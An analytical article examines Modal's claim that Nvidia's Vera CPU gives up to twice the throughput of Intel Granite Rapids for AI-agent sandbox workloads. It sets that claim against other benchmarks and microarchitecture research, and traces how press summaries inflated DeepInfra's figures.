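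Modal's hosts probably run under all of these conditions at different times. Light load should be common, but a training job that starts hundreds of sandboxes together could put a host in the bottom row's conditions for a minute or two. The benefit to Modal depends on how often that happens and how much slowdown it accepts. EconoTimes reports neither, so we can't calculate from the headline figure how many servers Modal would save.

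An "up to" figure is also the highest of several measured ratios, and random variation tends to push the highest value above the true one. The effect can be large if each measurement comes from only a few runs. In tests by DeepInfra, a Granite Rapids machine supported 192 agents on its best day, while x86 chips otherwise supported 160. That result reduced Vera's lead from 1.6 to 1.33 times.

If two servers have the same number of tasks in progress and one has twice the throughput, its tasks must take half as long. Modal reported task times that were similar, or only sometimes shorter. Those times are consistent with twice the throughput if the Vera machine had about twice as many tasks in progress during the comparison, which would be the best result for Modal.

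Other explanations are less favourable. The task times may have been measured under a lighter load than the throughput figure, or many tasks on the Intel machine may have failed verification or run past the end of the counting period. EconoTimes does not report how many tasks were in progress for either measurement.

### Whether Modal compared Vera with AMD chips

In its two reports on Modal's announcement, EconoTimes attributes the twofold result to a comparison with Granite Rapids and mentions no AMD test machine. Killian's headline includes AMD, but in the article the result comes from the same comparison.

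Tom's Hardware reported a broader claim on 20 October, that in Modal's "preliminary evaluations" Vera could deliver twice the throughput of the company's existing AMD and Intel processors. The article cited Reuters for the news that Modal would use Vera. EconoTimes also drew on the Reuters report, but only for Modal's plan to keep using Intel and AMD chips and for a remark by Bernhardsson about how the company chooses hardware.

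Modal may therefore have told Reuters about tests on AMD machines that it did not describe in its announcement. Or someone may have conflated two true statements, that Vera had up to twice the throughput of an Intel machine and that Modal's existing machines use Intel and AMD processors. Coutand's phrase "comparable x86 hardware" fits either explanation, because Intel and AMD both make x86 chips.

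The Intel comparison has much better support than the AMD one. Modal named the test, described how it worked and published a chart. For the AMD claim, it apparently published neither a measurement nor the chip's model number. The word "existing" could also refer to many different chips. *AI cloud startup Modal raises $750M at $15.75B valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Modal rents hardware from more than 20 cloud providers, so its AMD processors probably come from several generations. If Vera had twice the throughput of an old EPYC chip, that would be little evidence of how it compares with Turin.

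In Modal's published result, Vera outperformed an Intel Granite Rapids machine by up to two times. The size of any lead over AMD in the same test is unknown. For anyone choosing between Vera and AMD's Turin, a direct comparison such as Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Nvidia’s Vera CPU for the data center* is a better starting point.

### Twice per core or twice per machine

EconoTimes compares one server with another, while Coutand reports up to twice the throughput "per core". The two claims are equivalent only if both machines had the same number of cores. For other cases, the conversion between single chips is

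lead per chip = lead per core × (Vera's cores ÷ the rival chip's cores)

Vera has 88 cores. Suppose the rival is a hypothetical Intel chip with 128. If Vera has twice the throughput per core, its lead per chip is

2 × 88 ÷ 128 = 1.375

If it has twice the throughput per chip, its lead per core is

2 × 128 ÷ 88 ≈ 2.9

A buyer who expected the second result and got the first would need about 45% more Vera chips than planned.

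Modal's single-task results make a per-core lead of 2.9 times hard to believe. If a Vera core were 1.2 times as fast as an Intel core when each runs one task alone (a hypothetical figure, since EconoTimes gives none), contention would have to slow the Intel cores 2.4 times as much as Vera's to produce that lead under load. A lead of 2 times would require only 1.7 times as much. DeepInfra's tests, which gave every chip an identical 20-core partition, also found a smaller lead, with Vera running 1.33 to 1.6 times as many agents per core.

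Coutand's per-core version is therefore more plausible if the Intel machine had many more cores. But "comparable" may mean that Modal matched the number of cores, which would make both versions correct. The number of chips in each server could also explain the difference. Vera servers can have one or two chips, according to a daily.dev summary of Nvidia's specifications. A two-chip Vera server has 176 cores, so twice the throughput of a hypothetical 128-core Intel server would mean only about 1.45 times as much per core.

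The word "core" can be ambiguous. In the same list as Modal's result, Coutand writes that the database ClickHouse scaled almost evenly across 176 cores, which could mean the cores of two Vera chips or the 176 hardware threads that Lockwood (2026), in *NVIDIA Vera*, lists for one. Counting virtual processors as cores would also distort a comparison. An Intel machine with 88 virtual processors has 44 physical cores, so an 88-core Vera machine with twice its throughput would only match it per physical core. Modal is unlikely to have made this mistake, since its own prices distinguish the two, but a reader can't check that from Nvidia's one-line summary.

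Other results for Vera use yet another unit. Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Aims Vera Rubin at Agentic Post-Training With Proven CoreWeave Results* reports that the AI company Prime Intellect got 30% more sandbox throughput per CPU than with x86 alternatives. If the x86 chip had 128 cores, Vera's throughput per core would be almost 1.9 times as high, but if it had 64, Vera would be about 5% behind per core. Prime Intellect's 30% and Modal's factor of two therefore don't show that one company found a much larger benefit than the other.

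Cozma and Lam criticise Nvidia for a similar lack of definition in its white paper on Vera. They write that Nvidia bases a 1.8-fold result for reinforcement learning on an unlabelled pictogram and presents undefined performance ratios as proof of what causes the chip's advantage. They consider the core formidable and think Nvidia's presentation does it a disservice.

Throughput per core is the more useful measure for Modal if a cloud provider charges by the core, because it determines what each task costs. If Modal rents whole servers, total throughput per server is more useful.

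### Missing specifications

A buyer would need several other facts to judge the result. The table shows which of them EconoTimes and Nvidia's blog provide for Modal's test.

| Fact | Published information | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Vera model | 88 cores and memory bandwidth of up to 1.2 terabytes per second | Sets the core count on one side of the comparison |
| Intel model | Granite Rapids generation only | Models differ in core count and speed |
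| Chips per server | None | A second chip can nearly double throughput |
| Hardware threads in use | None | A second thread per core adds some throughput under load |
| Memory size | None | A server short of memory may slow down or stop tasks |
| Power use | None | Determines how many servers a data centre can run |
| Price | None | Determines the cost of each task |
| Number of runs | None | Shows how much of the lead could be chance |
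| Owner of the test hardware | Modal received its first Vera server the week before the announcement | Shows who chose and configured the machines |

The most important omission is probably the model of the Intel chip. Reviewers usually need to be more specific than "Granite Rapids", and Tom's Hardware identifies the chips in its own comparison as Granite Rapids-AP, the branch of the family with the largest models. Modal's machine could have used a chip from that branch or a much smaller one.

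Thread settings could change the result by about a fifth. DeepInfra found that using both threads on each Vera core raised throughput by 20.5% at high load. If Modal used both threads per core on one machine but only one on the other, part of the measured lead would come from that difference. This could happen unintentionally, because cloud providers sometimes turn the second thread off.

Price matters as much as throughput for a company that rents most of its hardware. In a hypothetical case, an Intel server costs $4 an hour and completes 3,600 tasks in that time, while a Vera server costs $6 and completes 7,200. Vera has twice the throughput, but the cost per thousand tasks falls by only 25%, from $1.11 to $0.83. If Vera cost $8 an hour, there would be no saving. Power use has a similar effect in a data centre that has reached the limit of its electricity supply, where servers with twice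 the throughput and 1.5 times the power use would raise total output by a third.

EconoTimes does not report whether Modal ran the test on its own first Vera server or earlier, on a machine that belonged to Nvidia or a cloud provider. If Modal used its own server, it had at most about two weeks to set it up, run the tasks and publish the results. That is long enough to replay 50 tasks many times, but not to learn much about how the server behaves over months of use. If Modal used someone else's machine, the owner might have tuned it more carefully than Modal tuned its Intel one. EconoTimes also does not report whether Modal bought, rented or borrowed the server it received.

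### Modal's ties to Nvidia

Modal has a commercial relationship with Nvidia beyond this test. GPUs are central to Modal's business, and its product updates advertise access to Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell. Modal also wants more Vera servers, so it has an interest in staying on good terms with Nvidia, whose products are in heavy demand. Nvidia names Modal among the partners and early adopters on its blog and uses the test result to promote the chip.

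There is no documented sign that Nvidia owns part of Modal. Modal (2026) named General Catalyst and Redpoint as lead investors in its $355 million funding round in May, and Menlo, Bain Capital Ventures and Accel as new investors. It said all its existing major investors also took part, but did not name them there. For the October round, the research firm Sacra lists Accel, Kleiner Perkins and five existing investors, none of them Nvidia. Deutscher counts "a half-dozen" existing investors in that round, so Sacra's list may be missing one or so. Nvidia could still hold a small or indirect stake that neither company has publicised.

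Neither EconoTimes nor Coutand mentions a payment or discount from Nvidia for the test. Modal's maximum is higher than the figure in Nvidia's specifications, which daily.dev summarises as up to 1.5 times the sandbox performance of x86 platforms. The two companies may have used different rival chips, workloads and units, so the higher figure doesn't necessarily mean that Modal was generous to Nvidia.

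Modal also has a financial reason to get the comparison right. Deutscher reports that sandboxes bring in nearly a third of its revenue, which at the current rate is roughly $300 million a year. If Modal filled its fleet with a chip that performed badly on customers' work, it would bear much of the cost. It has less reason to publish every unflattering result, but it did disclose that Vera's lead was small and inconsistent when tasks ran alone. Coutand's summary for Nvidia omits that finding.

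## Why Vera may do better under load, and whether Arm is the reason

A task that runs alone on a server has the chip's shared cache, memory connections and most of its power budget to itself. On a full server it gets only a fraction of each. If Vera loses less speed than a rival as its cores fill up, a small lead on single tasks can grow into a large one. For chips with equal numbers of cores,

lead under load = lead on single tasks × (share of speed Vera keeps ÷ share of speed the rival keeps)

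Suppose a Vera core is 1.15 times as fast as an Intel core when each runs one task. If Vera keeps 80% of its speed when the chip is fully loaded and Intel keeps 46%, Vera becomes twice as fast per core. Several smaller causes could together explain that increase. For example, three causes that each favour Vera by a factor of 1.2 would have almost the same effect (1.15 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 ≈ 1.99).

Even without contention, a server's lead can grow under load because it has more cores. Two servers with equally fast cores, one with 176 and the other with 96, would perform the same until 96 tasks were running. With 176 tasks, the larger server would complete 1.83 times as many in the same time. Modal hasn't published the number of chips in its servers, so a difference in core count could account for some of the result.

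The most detailed evidence on how Vera behaves as its load increases comes from supercomputing research. In *NVIDIA Vera: A Microarchitecture-Level Comparison with Grace, Turin, and Granite Rapids*, Moore, Green and McIntosh-Smith (2026) compared one Vera chip at the University of Bristol with Nvidia's earlier Grace, AMD's EPYC 9R45 (a 96-core Turin) and Intel's Xeon 6975P-C (a 96-core Granite Rapids). They rented the AMD and Intel servers from Amazon and used the same compiler throughout. They ran small tests of memory, cache and communication between cores, then nine standard computing kernels, four cut-down scientific programs and six full applications.

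Nvidia supplied the Vera chip, a pre-release sample with its power capped at 450 watts. The researchers ran each of the larger programs only once per configuration, so small differences could be due to chance. None of the programs was an AI agent's workload, but the small tests measure the parts of a chip that programs have to share on any busy server.

### The Olympus core

A core has to decode each instruction into internal operations before carrying it out. Olympus can decode ten instructions per clock cycle. For comparison, Moore and colleagues give figures of six operations per cycle for the cores in Grace and Granite Rapids and eight for AMD's Zen 5, although those figures describe a slightly different stage of the core.

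Programs rarely fill a core that wide, because many instructions have to wait for data or for an earlier result. Much of Olympus's circuitry is meant to shorten these waits. A branch predictor guesses which way the program will go at each decision. Prefetchers load data before the program needs it. Value prediction guesses the result of a slow operation so that later instructions can go ahead, and the core redoes the work if the guess was wrong.

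Cozma and Lam regard value prediction as one of Vera's more unusual features, though Apple's cores have it too and AMD has used a limited form. They consider the other features less novel. AMD already had a neural branch predictor in 2012, and Granite Rapids has a prefetcher that follows pointers in memory, as Nvidia's "graph prefetcher" does, though Nvidia's may follow more complicated chains of pointers.

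All of this helps a task that has the core to itself, so on its own it would give Vera a similar lead at light and heavy load. But Modal found a small and inconsistent lead on single tasks. That is awkward for Nvidia's marketing, which presents single-threaded speed as Vera's main advantage for agents, according to *Nvidia touts Vera CPU's single-threaded performance as its agentic AI advantage* (Ferreira, 2026). Modal's result fits much better with the more careful claim on Nvidia's developer site that agents need strong single-thread performance "even when the socket is fully loaded".

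### Two threads on one core

When a server has more busy programs than cores, some cores have to run two threads at once, which is called simultaneous multithreading (SMT). Intel's version is Hyper-Threading and Nvidia's is Spatial Multithreading. In both, the core can keep working on one thread while the other waits for memory.

Intel and Nvidia divide the core differently. Under Intel's Hyper-Threading, the threads split some of the core's buffers but compete for its execution units, the circuits that do the calculations. Nvidia's Olympus core gives each thread half of nearly everything except the caches, so while both threads are active, neither can use the other's spare capacity. If one goes idle, the other can use the whole core.

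Suppose a core can execute eight instructions per cycle and runs two programs, one that could use six of those slots and another that could use two. If the programs share the execution units freely, they fill all eight slots. If the core splits the units evenly, the first program gets only four slots and the total falls to six. But if the second program becomes busier and could also use six, the first might get anywhere from two to six under free sharing, while an even split still guarantees it four. Nvidia's even split gives up some peak output for predictability, which is useful to a company that promises to keep customers' programs from disturbing one another.

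Cozma and Lam say Nvidia's white paper overstates this contrast. One diagram shows threads on an x86 core taking turns at every stage, so that one always waits for the other, which they call a major technical error. Threads typically do take turns in the early stages, where the core fetches and decodes instructions, but the execution and memory stages can work on both threads in the same cycle. Cozma and Lam conclude that Spatial Multithreading is still a form of SMT. The idea that ordinary SMT makes threads take turns also appeared in the press, for example in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia unveils details of new 88 core Vera CPUs*.

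The second thread brought a modest gain, making Vera 11% faster on average across the scientific applications that Moore and colleagues tested. Intel's Hyper-Threading added 5% on the applications where it helped, and the AMD server did not offer a second thread. If agent code behaved the same way, the difference in threading would increase Vera's lead over Intel by about 6% (1.11 ÷ 1.05). With the 20.5% gain that DeepInfra measured on Vera, the increase would be about 15%, still far from a factor of two. DeepInfra attributes its gain to the second thread taking over the housekeeping of virtual machines, which Modal's test in Docker containers probably did not involve.

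The effect of running two threads per core varies widely between programs, however. Neutral, a simulation of neutrons that spends much of its time waiting for memory, ran 1.91 times as fast on Vera with two threads per core as with one. A Fourier-transform kernel ran 0.61 times as fast, because the two threads pushed each other's data out of the cache. Compilers and file searches also wait for memory a lot, so they might gain more than average.

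### Clock speeds

A chip can usually run a few cores faster than it can run all of them, because the limits on power and heat apply to the whole chip. As more cores start work, the chip lowers their clock speed to stay within those limits.

The drop in clock speed as more cores become active can by itself change which chip is faster. Suppose one chip runs at 4.0 gigahertz with a single core active and 3.0 with all of them active, while another runs at 3.5 and 3.4. If both do the same work per cycle, the second chip is 12.5% slower on a single task and 13% faster when all cores are busy.

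Nvidia says that agents need, among other things, high performance with all cores active, and that Vera provides it. Clock readings at light and heavy load would test this directly, but they are hard to find. Cozma and Lam point out that Nvidia did not allow the hardware site Phoronix to monitor frequency or power when it reviewed an early Vera system in May 2026. Moore and colleagues checked clock speeds while investigating some odd results but did not publish a comparison across loads. Falling clock speeds on the Intel machine are a plausible explanation, but there is almost no public evidence for or against it.

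### Memory bandwidth per core

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data that can move between the processor and main memory each second. Vera uses LPDDR5X, a low-power type of memory, through 32 channels that each carry four bytes at a time, 9.6 billion times a second:

9.6 billion × 4 bytes × 32 ≈ 1,229 gigabytes per second

That is the theoretical maximum, which Nvidia rounds to 1.2 terabytes per second. Moore and colleagues measured 1,088 gigabytes per second with STREAM, a standard test that reads and writes arrays far too large to fit in the cache. The table shows their measurements divided by the number of active cores.

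| Chip | Cores | Bandwidth with all cores active (GB/s) | Per core, all active (GB/s) | Per core, 12 active (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Vera | 88 | 1,088 | 12.4 | 60 |
| Nvidia Grace | 72 | 449 | 6.2 | 24 |
| Intel Xeon 6975P-C | 96 | 553 | 5.8 | 18 |
| AMD EPYC 9R45 | 96 | 332 | 3.5 | 27 |

On a full chip, each Vera core has 2.1 times as much bandwidth as an Intel core and 3.6 times as much as an AMD one. Bandwidth may not explain Modal's factor of two, even though the Intel ratio is close to it. Vera's bandwidth lead over Intel is even larger with 12 cores active, at 3.4 times, yet Modal saw little advantage on a lightly loaded machine.

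The two findings are compatible because extra bandwidth helps only when programs would otherwise run short of bandwidth. If every task needs 4 gigabytes per second to run at full speed, both chips can supply that to every core, so bandwidth gives Vera no advantage. If every task needs 8, Vera still supplies all of it, but each Intel core gets only 72% of what it needs. If every task needs 12, the Intel cores get less than half, and bandwidth alone makes each Vera core about twice as fast.

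It is doubtful that Modal's tasks need that much memory bandwidth. Compilation and Git operations mostly handle small pieces of data, many of which are already in the cache. They usually wait for a particular item to arrive rather than use up the bandwidth. Dozens of containers with different data need more bandwidth than one, so demand could still be high on a full server. Measuring memory traffic during Modal's test would settle this, but neither EconoTimes nor Nvidia's blog gives a measurement.

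The per-core figures also depend on the chip model. Some Granite Rapids chips have more memory channels than the one in the table. A 64-core Turin with the same total bandwidth as the 96-core chip would have 5.2 gigabytes per second for each core.

### Private and shared cache

Each Olympus core has 2 megabytes of private cache, and all 88 share another 164 megabytes. A task that runs alone can use most of the shared cache. When every core is busy, an equal share is only 1.9 megabytes per core, so data that would fit in the cache for a task running alone may have to come from main memory, which takes much longer.

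The same effect applies to the Intel and AMD chips, but they have more shared cache. A 96-core Turin usually has about 384 megabytes, or 4 megabytes per core, and a 96-core Granite Rapids has about 480, or 5 per core. Moore and colleagues' array sizes for STREAM are consistent with those totals. AMD divides its cache among groups of eight cores, so one task cannot easily use all of it. Even so, capacity alone would favour the x86 chips. If cache contributes to Vera's lead, the reason must be faster access or better prefetching.

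Moore and colleagues found some support for that. They timed a program that follows a long chain of random addresses, where each step has to wait for the previous one. Vera was the fastest of the four chips for data sets of up to 128 megabytes, but the slowest above 512 megabytes. The test was unusually favorable to Vera's prefetcher, which can record a sequence of cache misses and replay it, because the program followed the same chain repeatedly. An agent that searches a folder once would benefit less. The test also used only one core at a time, so it is weak evidence about how the cache performs when 88 programs share it.

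### One piece of silicon or several

Nvidia puts all of Vera's cores on one die, a single piece of silicon, and the memory controllers and other connections on separate dies. AMD and Intel spread their cores over several dies, up to a dozen in AMD's case, according to the server-hardware publication ServeTheHome. Data takes longer to arrive when it crosses between dies.

Moore and colleagues measured how long one core takes to read a value that another has just written. On Vera this never took more than 77 nanoseconds, and the average was 31% below Intel's. On the Intel chip, which has three compute dies, it took 45 to 61 nanoseconds within a die and about 14 more for each crossing between dies. The AMD chip had both the shortest and the longest times, with about 27 nanoseconds within a group of eight cores and 130 to 244 between groups.

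Redpanda, which makes software for streaming data, measured how much data a chip's cores could exchange. ServeTheHome reports that Vera was behind when few cores took part and well ahead by 64 cores. This resembles the growing lead that Modal saw, but Redpanda's cores exchanged data constantly, while Modal's containers ran separate tasks that didn't need to communicate.

However, containers on one host share a Linux kernel, and their cores sometimes have to take turns holding the same lock. A lock can change hands at most 13 million times a second if each handover takes 77 nanoseconds, but only 5 million times if it takes 200. If faster handovers are the main cause of the advantage, Vera's lead should be larger over AMD than over Intel, because AMD's longest delays are much worse. A published test on an AMD machine would help check this.

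Memory can also be nearer to some cores than to others. Engineers call this non-uniform memory access, or NUMA, and the operating system may divide a server into several "nodes" so that programs can use the memory closest to them. Cozma and Lam object that Nvidia presents a layout of 32 nodes as unavoidable on x86, when the layout is configurable. The Bristol servers support their objection, since the Turin chip appeared as a single node and the Granite Rapids chip as three.

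Changing that setting does not bring the cores closer together. Turin had long delays between groups of cores on a server with only one node, so Nvidia is right that distance matters, even if its picture of the layout is unfair. Moore and colleagues also had to place threads carefully on the Intel and AMD chips to reach high bandwidth with only some cores active, whereas placement made no difference on Vera. On an overcommitted host, the operating system keeps moving programs between cores, so a chip that performs well regardless of placement may have an advantage that a well-tuned benchmark would not show.

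### How much the differences add up to

The full applications show the combined effect of all these features on a busy chip. Across the six that Moore and colleagues ran, Vera averaged 1.89 times Grace's speed, and Intel's Granite Rapids averaged 1.72 times. Vera was therefore about 10% faster than Granite Rapids, or 20% faster per core, which is a far smaller lead than Modal found.

Results varied much more between programs than the averages suggest. Vera did especially well on OpenFOAM, which simulates the flow of air and liquids and needs a lot of memory bandwidth. On the molecular simulator GROMACS, Intel was 1.65 times as fast as Vera. On miniBUDE, which predicts how two molecules fit together, AMD was 2.38 times as fast as Vera. Both programs repeat the same arithmetic across long rows of numbers. Vera's vector units handle 128 bits at a time, while those in AMD's Turin handle 512.

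Compilers, Git and file searches do little arithmetic of this kind, so Modal's tasks would hardly expose Vera's main weakness. That is one reason to expect Vera to lead by more in Modal's test than in Bristol's, but it doesn't explain why the lead grows with load.

The nine kernels are more relevant to scaling, because the researchers ran them on increasing numbers of cores. Vera was fastest at every core count on seven of them, and on several its speed kept rising where the x86 chips levelled off. This is the best independent evidence that Vera performs well under full load. But each kernel is one program whose threads work together on shared data, so it depends more on bandwidth and communication than dozens of unrelated containers would. On one kernel with a large data set, Turin was 1.22 times as fast as Vera because Vera spent so much time translating memory addresses. On another, the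 Intel and AMD cores were busy only 53% and 61% of the time, for reasons the researchers could not identify, which makes Vera look better by comparison.

### Whether agent work favours Arm

Tom's Hardware wrote in the headline of its report on Modal that agent workflows are "said to favor Arm chips", but EconoTimes' two accounts of the announcement don't attribute that view to Modal. In those accounts, Modal mentions Arm as a source of extra engineering work and bases its case for Vera on throughput under load.

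Modal's plans also suggest that it is choosing a chip rather than an instruction set. Bernhardsson intends to test new Intel and AMD processors when they come out, according to *輝達奪AI初創公司Modal CPU晶片訂單*, a report in the Hong Kong financial newspaper 信報財經新聞. Modal would have less reason to test them if it thought x86 itself was the problem. Even Nvidia, which would benefit from an argument for Arm, gives other reasons on its developer site: cores that stay fast when the chip is full, bandwidth per core and predictable latency.

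An instruction set doesn't determine how many cores a chip has, how wide they are, or how much memory they can access and how quickly, so two chips that share one can perform very differently. Nvidia's Grace and Vera both use Arm, but Vera was nearly twice as fast on the Bristol applications. After adjusting for Vera's 22% higher core count, each of its cores was about 1.55 times as fast as Grace's. Phoronix also found a large gap between the two chips.

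Grace also fell well behind the Intel chip that Vera narrowly beat. If the instruction set decided the outcome, both Arm chips should have beaten the Intel chip or both should have lost to it. The comparison isn't perfect, because Grace is an older product with fewer cores and Vera supports a newer version of the Arm instruction set. But Nvidia also changed nearly everything else about the chip, including the core design and the memory, and those changes are a far more likely cause of Vera's better result.

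Arm may still help indirectly. Its standard instructions are all four bytes long, so it's easy to tell where each one starts. x86 instructions can be 1 to 15 bytes long, which makes it harder to decode many at once. Arm's fixed length probably made Vera's ten-wide decoder easier to build. But Grace also uses Arm and has a narrower core, while AMD gets eight operations per cycle out of x86. A wide decoder also helps most when a task has the core to itself, which is where Modal found the smallest difference.

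The features most likely to matter under load do not depend on Arm. Intel or AMD could build an x86 server chip with one large compute die, low-power memory and evenly split threads. Each of these choices has drawbacks. Cozma and Lam note that conventional EPYC and Xeon servers can take larger memory modules that are easier to replace, though they use more power and space. Arm can also be a disadvantage for software. Moore and colleagues attribute part of Vera's poor result on GROMACS to programmers having spent longer tuning such programs for x86.

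### What Modal's data can confirm

Modal's results are evidence against the simplest explanation, that each Vera core is twice as fast as an Intel core regardless of load. If that were true, Vera would have had a large lead on single tasks too. The results also confirm that load made a difference on these two machines.

Modal's results cannot show why Vera may do better under load, or whether Arm is the reason, because Modal compared one Vera machine with one Intel machine, and the two differ in cores, threads, clock speeds, memory, cache, dies and instruction set. EconoTimes reports no measurements from Modal that would separate the effects of these differences. The table gives a test for each explanation.

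| Possible cause | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| More cores in the Vera server | Use the same number of cores on both machines | Most of the lead under load disappears |
| Two threads per core | Turn off the second thread on both | Vera's lead shrinks |
| Clock speeds | Record frequency as the load rises | Intel's clock falls much further than Vera's |
| Memory bandwidth | Measure memory traffic during the test | The Intel machine reaches its limit as Vera pulls ahead |
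| Shared cache | Count cache misses per task at each load | Misses rise more on the Intel machine |
| Several compute dies | Keep each container's processes on one die | Intel's throughput recovers |
| Arm instruction set | Run the same tasks on Grace and other Arm chips | They also pull ahead of x86 under load |

Modal could narrow down the possible causes without new tests by publishing throughput at every load and the number of cores in each machine. If Vera pulled ahead only after the Intel machine had more tasks than cores, the most likely cause would be a difference in core count or threading. If it pulled ahead while the Intel machine still had idle cores, clock speeds, memory or cache would be more likely.

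## Tests by other companies that run agent code

Four other companies that run code for AI agents have compared Vera with x86 chips and found leads of 1.2 to about 8 times. The most detailed account is *We Benchmarked NVIDIA Vera, the CPU for Agents. Here's What We Measured* (2026), from DeepInfra, which runs AI models and agents as a cloud service. Prime Intellect, which sells tools for training agents, gave its result in March in *Leveraging NVIDIA to Build the Open Superintelligence Stack* (2026). The AI search company Perplexity described its result to Reuters (Nellis, *Perplexity says it plans to use Nvidia's new CPU*, 2026). The figures for Daytona, which sells sandboxes as Modal does, come from Coutand's summary on Nvidia's blog.

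| Company | Task | x86 chip | Unit | Vera's lead | Who supplied the Vera hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInfra | Replayed traffic from its own agent | AMD Turin, Intel Granite Rapids, Intel Sapphire Rapids | Time per step | 1.2, 1.76 and 2.2 times | Nvidia, through early access |
| Prime Intellect | Sandboxes for reinforcement learning | AMD Zen 5 on Amazon's cloud | Throughput per chip | 1.3 times | Not stated, but Vera was not yet publicly available |
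| Perplexity | Copying a code repository and running its tests | Not named | Time per job | About 1.5 times | Not stated |
| Daytona | Starting 1,000 sandboxes | Not named | Time until all are running | 8.2 times | Not stated |

### DeepInfra's step times

DeepInfra recorded traffic from an agent in production and replayed it at a fixed pace. As in Modal's test, no model ran during the measurements. Each agent turn included fixed amounts of three kinds of CPU work: orchestration (the decision-heavy code that directs an agent from step to step), launching programs in a sandbox, and moving large amounts of data through memory. Every chip used 20 physical cores with one thread each, and DeepInfra discarded any run that used other cores.

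DeepInfra chose its main measure, the time for one orchestration step, per core, without virtual machines, before it tested Vera. This prevents a tester from trying many measures and announcing the one with the largest lead. But DeepInfra does not list the rival chip as fixed in advance, and the choice of rival changes the result a great deal. The table divides each rival's step time by Vera's.

| Chip | Without virtual machines | Vera's lead | With virtual machines | Vera's lead |
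|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Vera | 29 ms | | 58 ms | |
| AMD Turin (Zen 5) | 35 ms | 35 ÷ 29 ≈ 1.2 | 87 ms | 87 ÷ 58 = 1.5 |
| Intel Granite Rapids | 51 ms | 51 ÷ 29 ≈ 1.76 | 103 ms | 103 ÷ 58 ≈ 1.78 |
| Intel Sapphire Rapids | 64 ms | 64 ÷ 29 ≈ 2.2 | 122 ms | 122 ÷ 58 ≈ 2.1 |

DeepInfra's headline figure is Vera's 2.2x lead over Sapphire Rapids, a 2023 Intel generation and the slowest chip in the test. DeepInfra also reports Vera's smaller leads over the other chips in the same post, and calls "fastest of all four" the honest way to describe the result.

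DeepInfra's test was meant to check Nvidia's claim that Vera is 1.8 times as fast as x86 chips on agents' CPU work. DeepInfra concluded that Vera had beaten the claim by a wide margin, but that depends on which x86 chips Nvidia meant. On its product page, Nvidia compares Vera with "traditional CPU infrastructure", which could include Sapphire Rapids. In a technical post, it gives the baseline for the 1.8 figure as "the latest x86 CPU". On DeepInfra's main measure, Vera led the two newer x86 chips by factors of 1.2, far below Nvidia's claim, and 1.76, which nearly matches it.

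The column without virtual machines most closely matches Modal's test. For those runs, DeepInfra used runc, the program Docker normally uses to run containers. The 1.76x lead over Granite Rapids is therefore the nearest thing to an outside check on Modal's figure of up to 2x, although DeepInfra timed one kind of step, while Modal counted finished tasks.

DeepInfra runs customers' agents in Kata, software that puts each container in a small virtual machine. Kata doubled Vera's step time but multiplied AMD's by 2.5, so Vera went from 1.2 times as fast as AMD to 1.5 times as fast. DeepInfra does not explain why Kata slowed AMD more. The 1.5 figure is probably more relevant to a company that sells isolated sandboxes, but Modal can't assume that gVisor would have the same effect.

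Isolating code in virtual machines also affected speed more than the choice of chip did. An AMD chip without virtual machines took 35 milliseconds per step, while Vera with them took 58. The slowdown was much greater for launching programs, which took roughly 5 to 13.5 times as long inside a virtual machine. For those launches, the slowdown on Arm was about half that on x86. DeepInfra concludes that anyone who hosts agents would gain more from reducing this overhead than from a faster CPU.

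### Clock speed in DeepInfra's results

DeepInfra also counted how many instructions the chips completed per clock cycle on the decision-heavy code. Vera averaged 3.62, and the two ranked Intel chips each averaged 2.44; there was no count for AMD. Vera's rate was 1.48 times Intel's, but Vera ran the code 1.76 times as fast as Granite Rapids. The remaining factor of about 1.19 (1.76 ÷ 1.48) must come from a higher clock speed or from needing fewer instructions for the same work. Granite Rapids was 25% faster than Sapphire Rapids at the same instruction rate, which suggests that clock speed mattered.

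The fifth machine in the test was one of DeepInfra's own production servers, with the same Granite Rapids silicon as the ranked chip. DeepInfra had limited its clock to about 2.55 gigahertz with all cores active to keep model serving at a predictable speed. The server completed more instructions per cycle than the ranked chip, 2.63 against 2.44, but was slower at agent work. A company that compares Vera with its own servers may therefore be measuring its own settings as well as the chip.

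### From faster steps to more agents

DeepInfra measured how many agents each chip could host by adding agents until 1% of responses took longer than six seconds or an error occurred. With virtual machines on 20 cores, Vera supported 256 agents, while the x86 chips supported 160 to 192. Vera's lead over Granite Rapids was smaller on this measure than on step time, where the ratio was 1.78.

The x86 chips took between 35 and 64 milliseconds for an orchestration step, but their basic task throughput was almost the same, at 89 to 97 tasks per second. This is not surprising, since orchestration is only part of an agent's turn. Sapphire Rapids, the slowest at orchestration, was the best x86 chip at moving data. The fixed pace of the replay may also have kept the x86 throughput figures close together, because a fast chip cannot finish requests that have not yet arrived. DeepInfra reports that Vera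 had the highest throughput but gives no figure for it.

The agent counts are also rather coarse. All are multiples of 32, which suggests that DeepInfra added agents 32 at a time. If so, a chip that scored 160 might have been able to run 190 agents.

Results from 20 cores do not scale up in proportion to a whole chip. At 256 agents per 20 cores, all 88 of Vera's cores would support about 1,126 agents, but DeepInfra ran 574 on the full chip, or 6.5 per core instead of 12.8. Response times were still within the limit, but the software that starts the virtual machines could not handle more. An operator with the same software would have to fix that before using the rest of the chip's capacity.

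DeepInfra also tested how much agents slow down when Vera runs another demanding program at the same time. While 256 agents ran on their 20 cores, another 56 cores ran a language model with about 20 billion parameters. Such a model repeatedly reads large amounts of data from memory as it generates text, so it competes with the agents for memory bandwidth. The agents' performance fell by less than 3%. This is good evidence that Vera resists contention, but DeepInfra reports no such test on the x86 chips, which might have done as well.

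### How 1.2 became 2.2

On 5 November Coutand wrote on Nvidia's blog that Vera was up to 2.2 times as fast as "the best x86 processor" in DeepInfra's test. This is wrong, because the 2.2 figure compares Vera with the slowest of the three chips. The best x86 processor at orchestration was AMD's Turin, and Vera was 1.2 times as fast as Turin without virtual machines and 1.5 times as fast with them.

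The wording was already looser in August. StorageNewsletter's *Benchmark Study from DeepInfra Confirms Nvidia Vera CPU Outperforms Leading CPUs* (2026), an edited version of DeepInfra's press release, gives the lead as up to 2.2 times "vs. competitive CPUs" and does not mention Sapphire Rapids. It also says the result doubled Nvidia's claim, but 120% faster is only 1.5 times the 80% Nvidia claimed.

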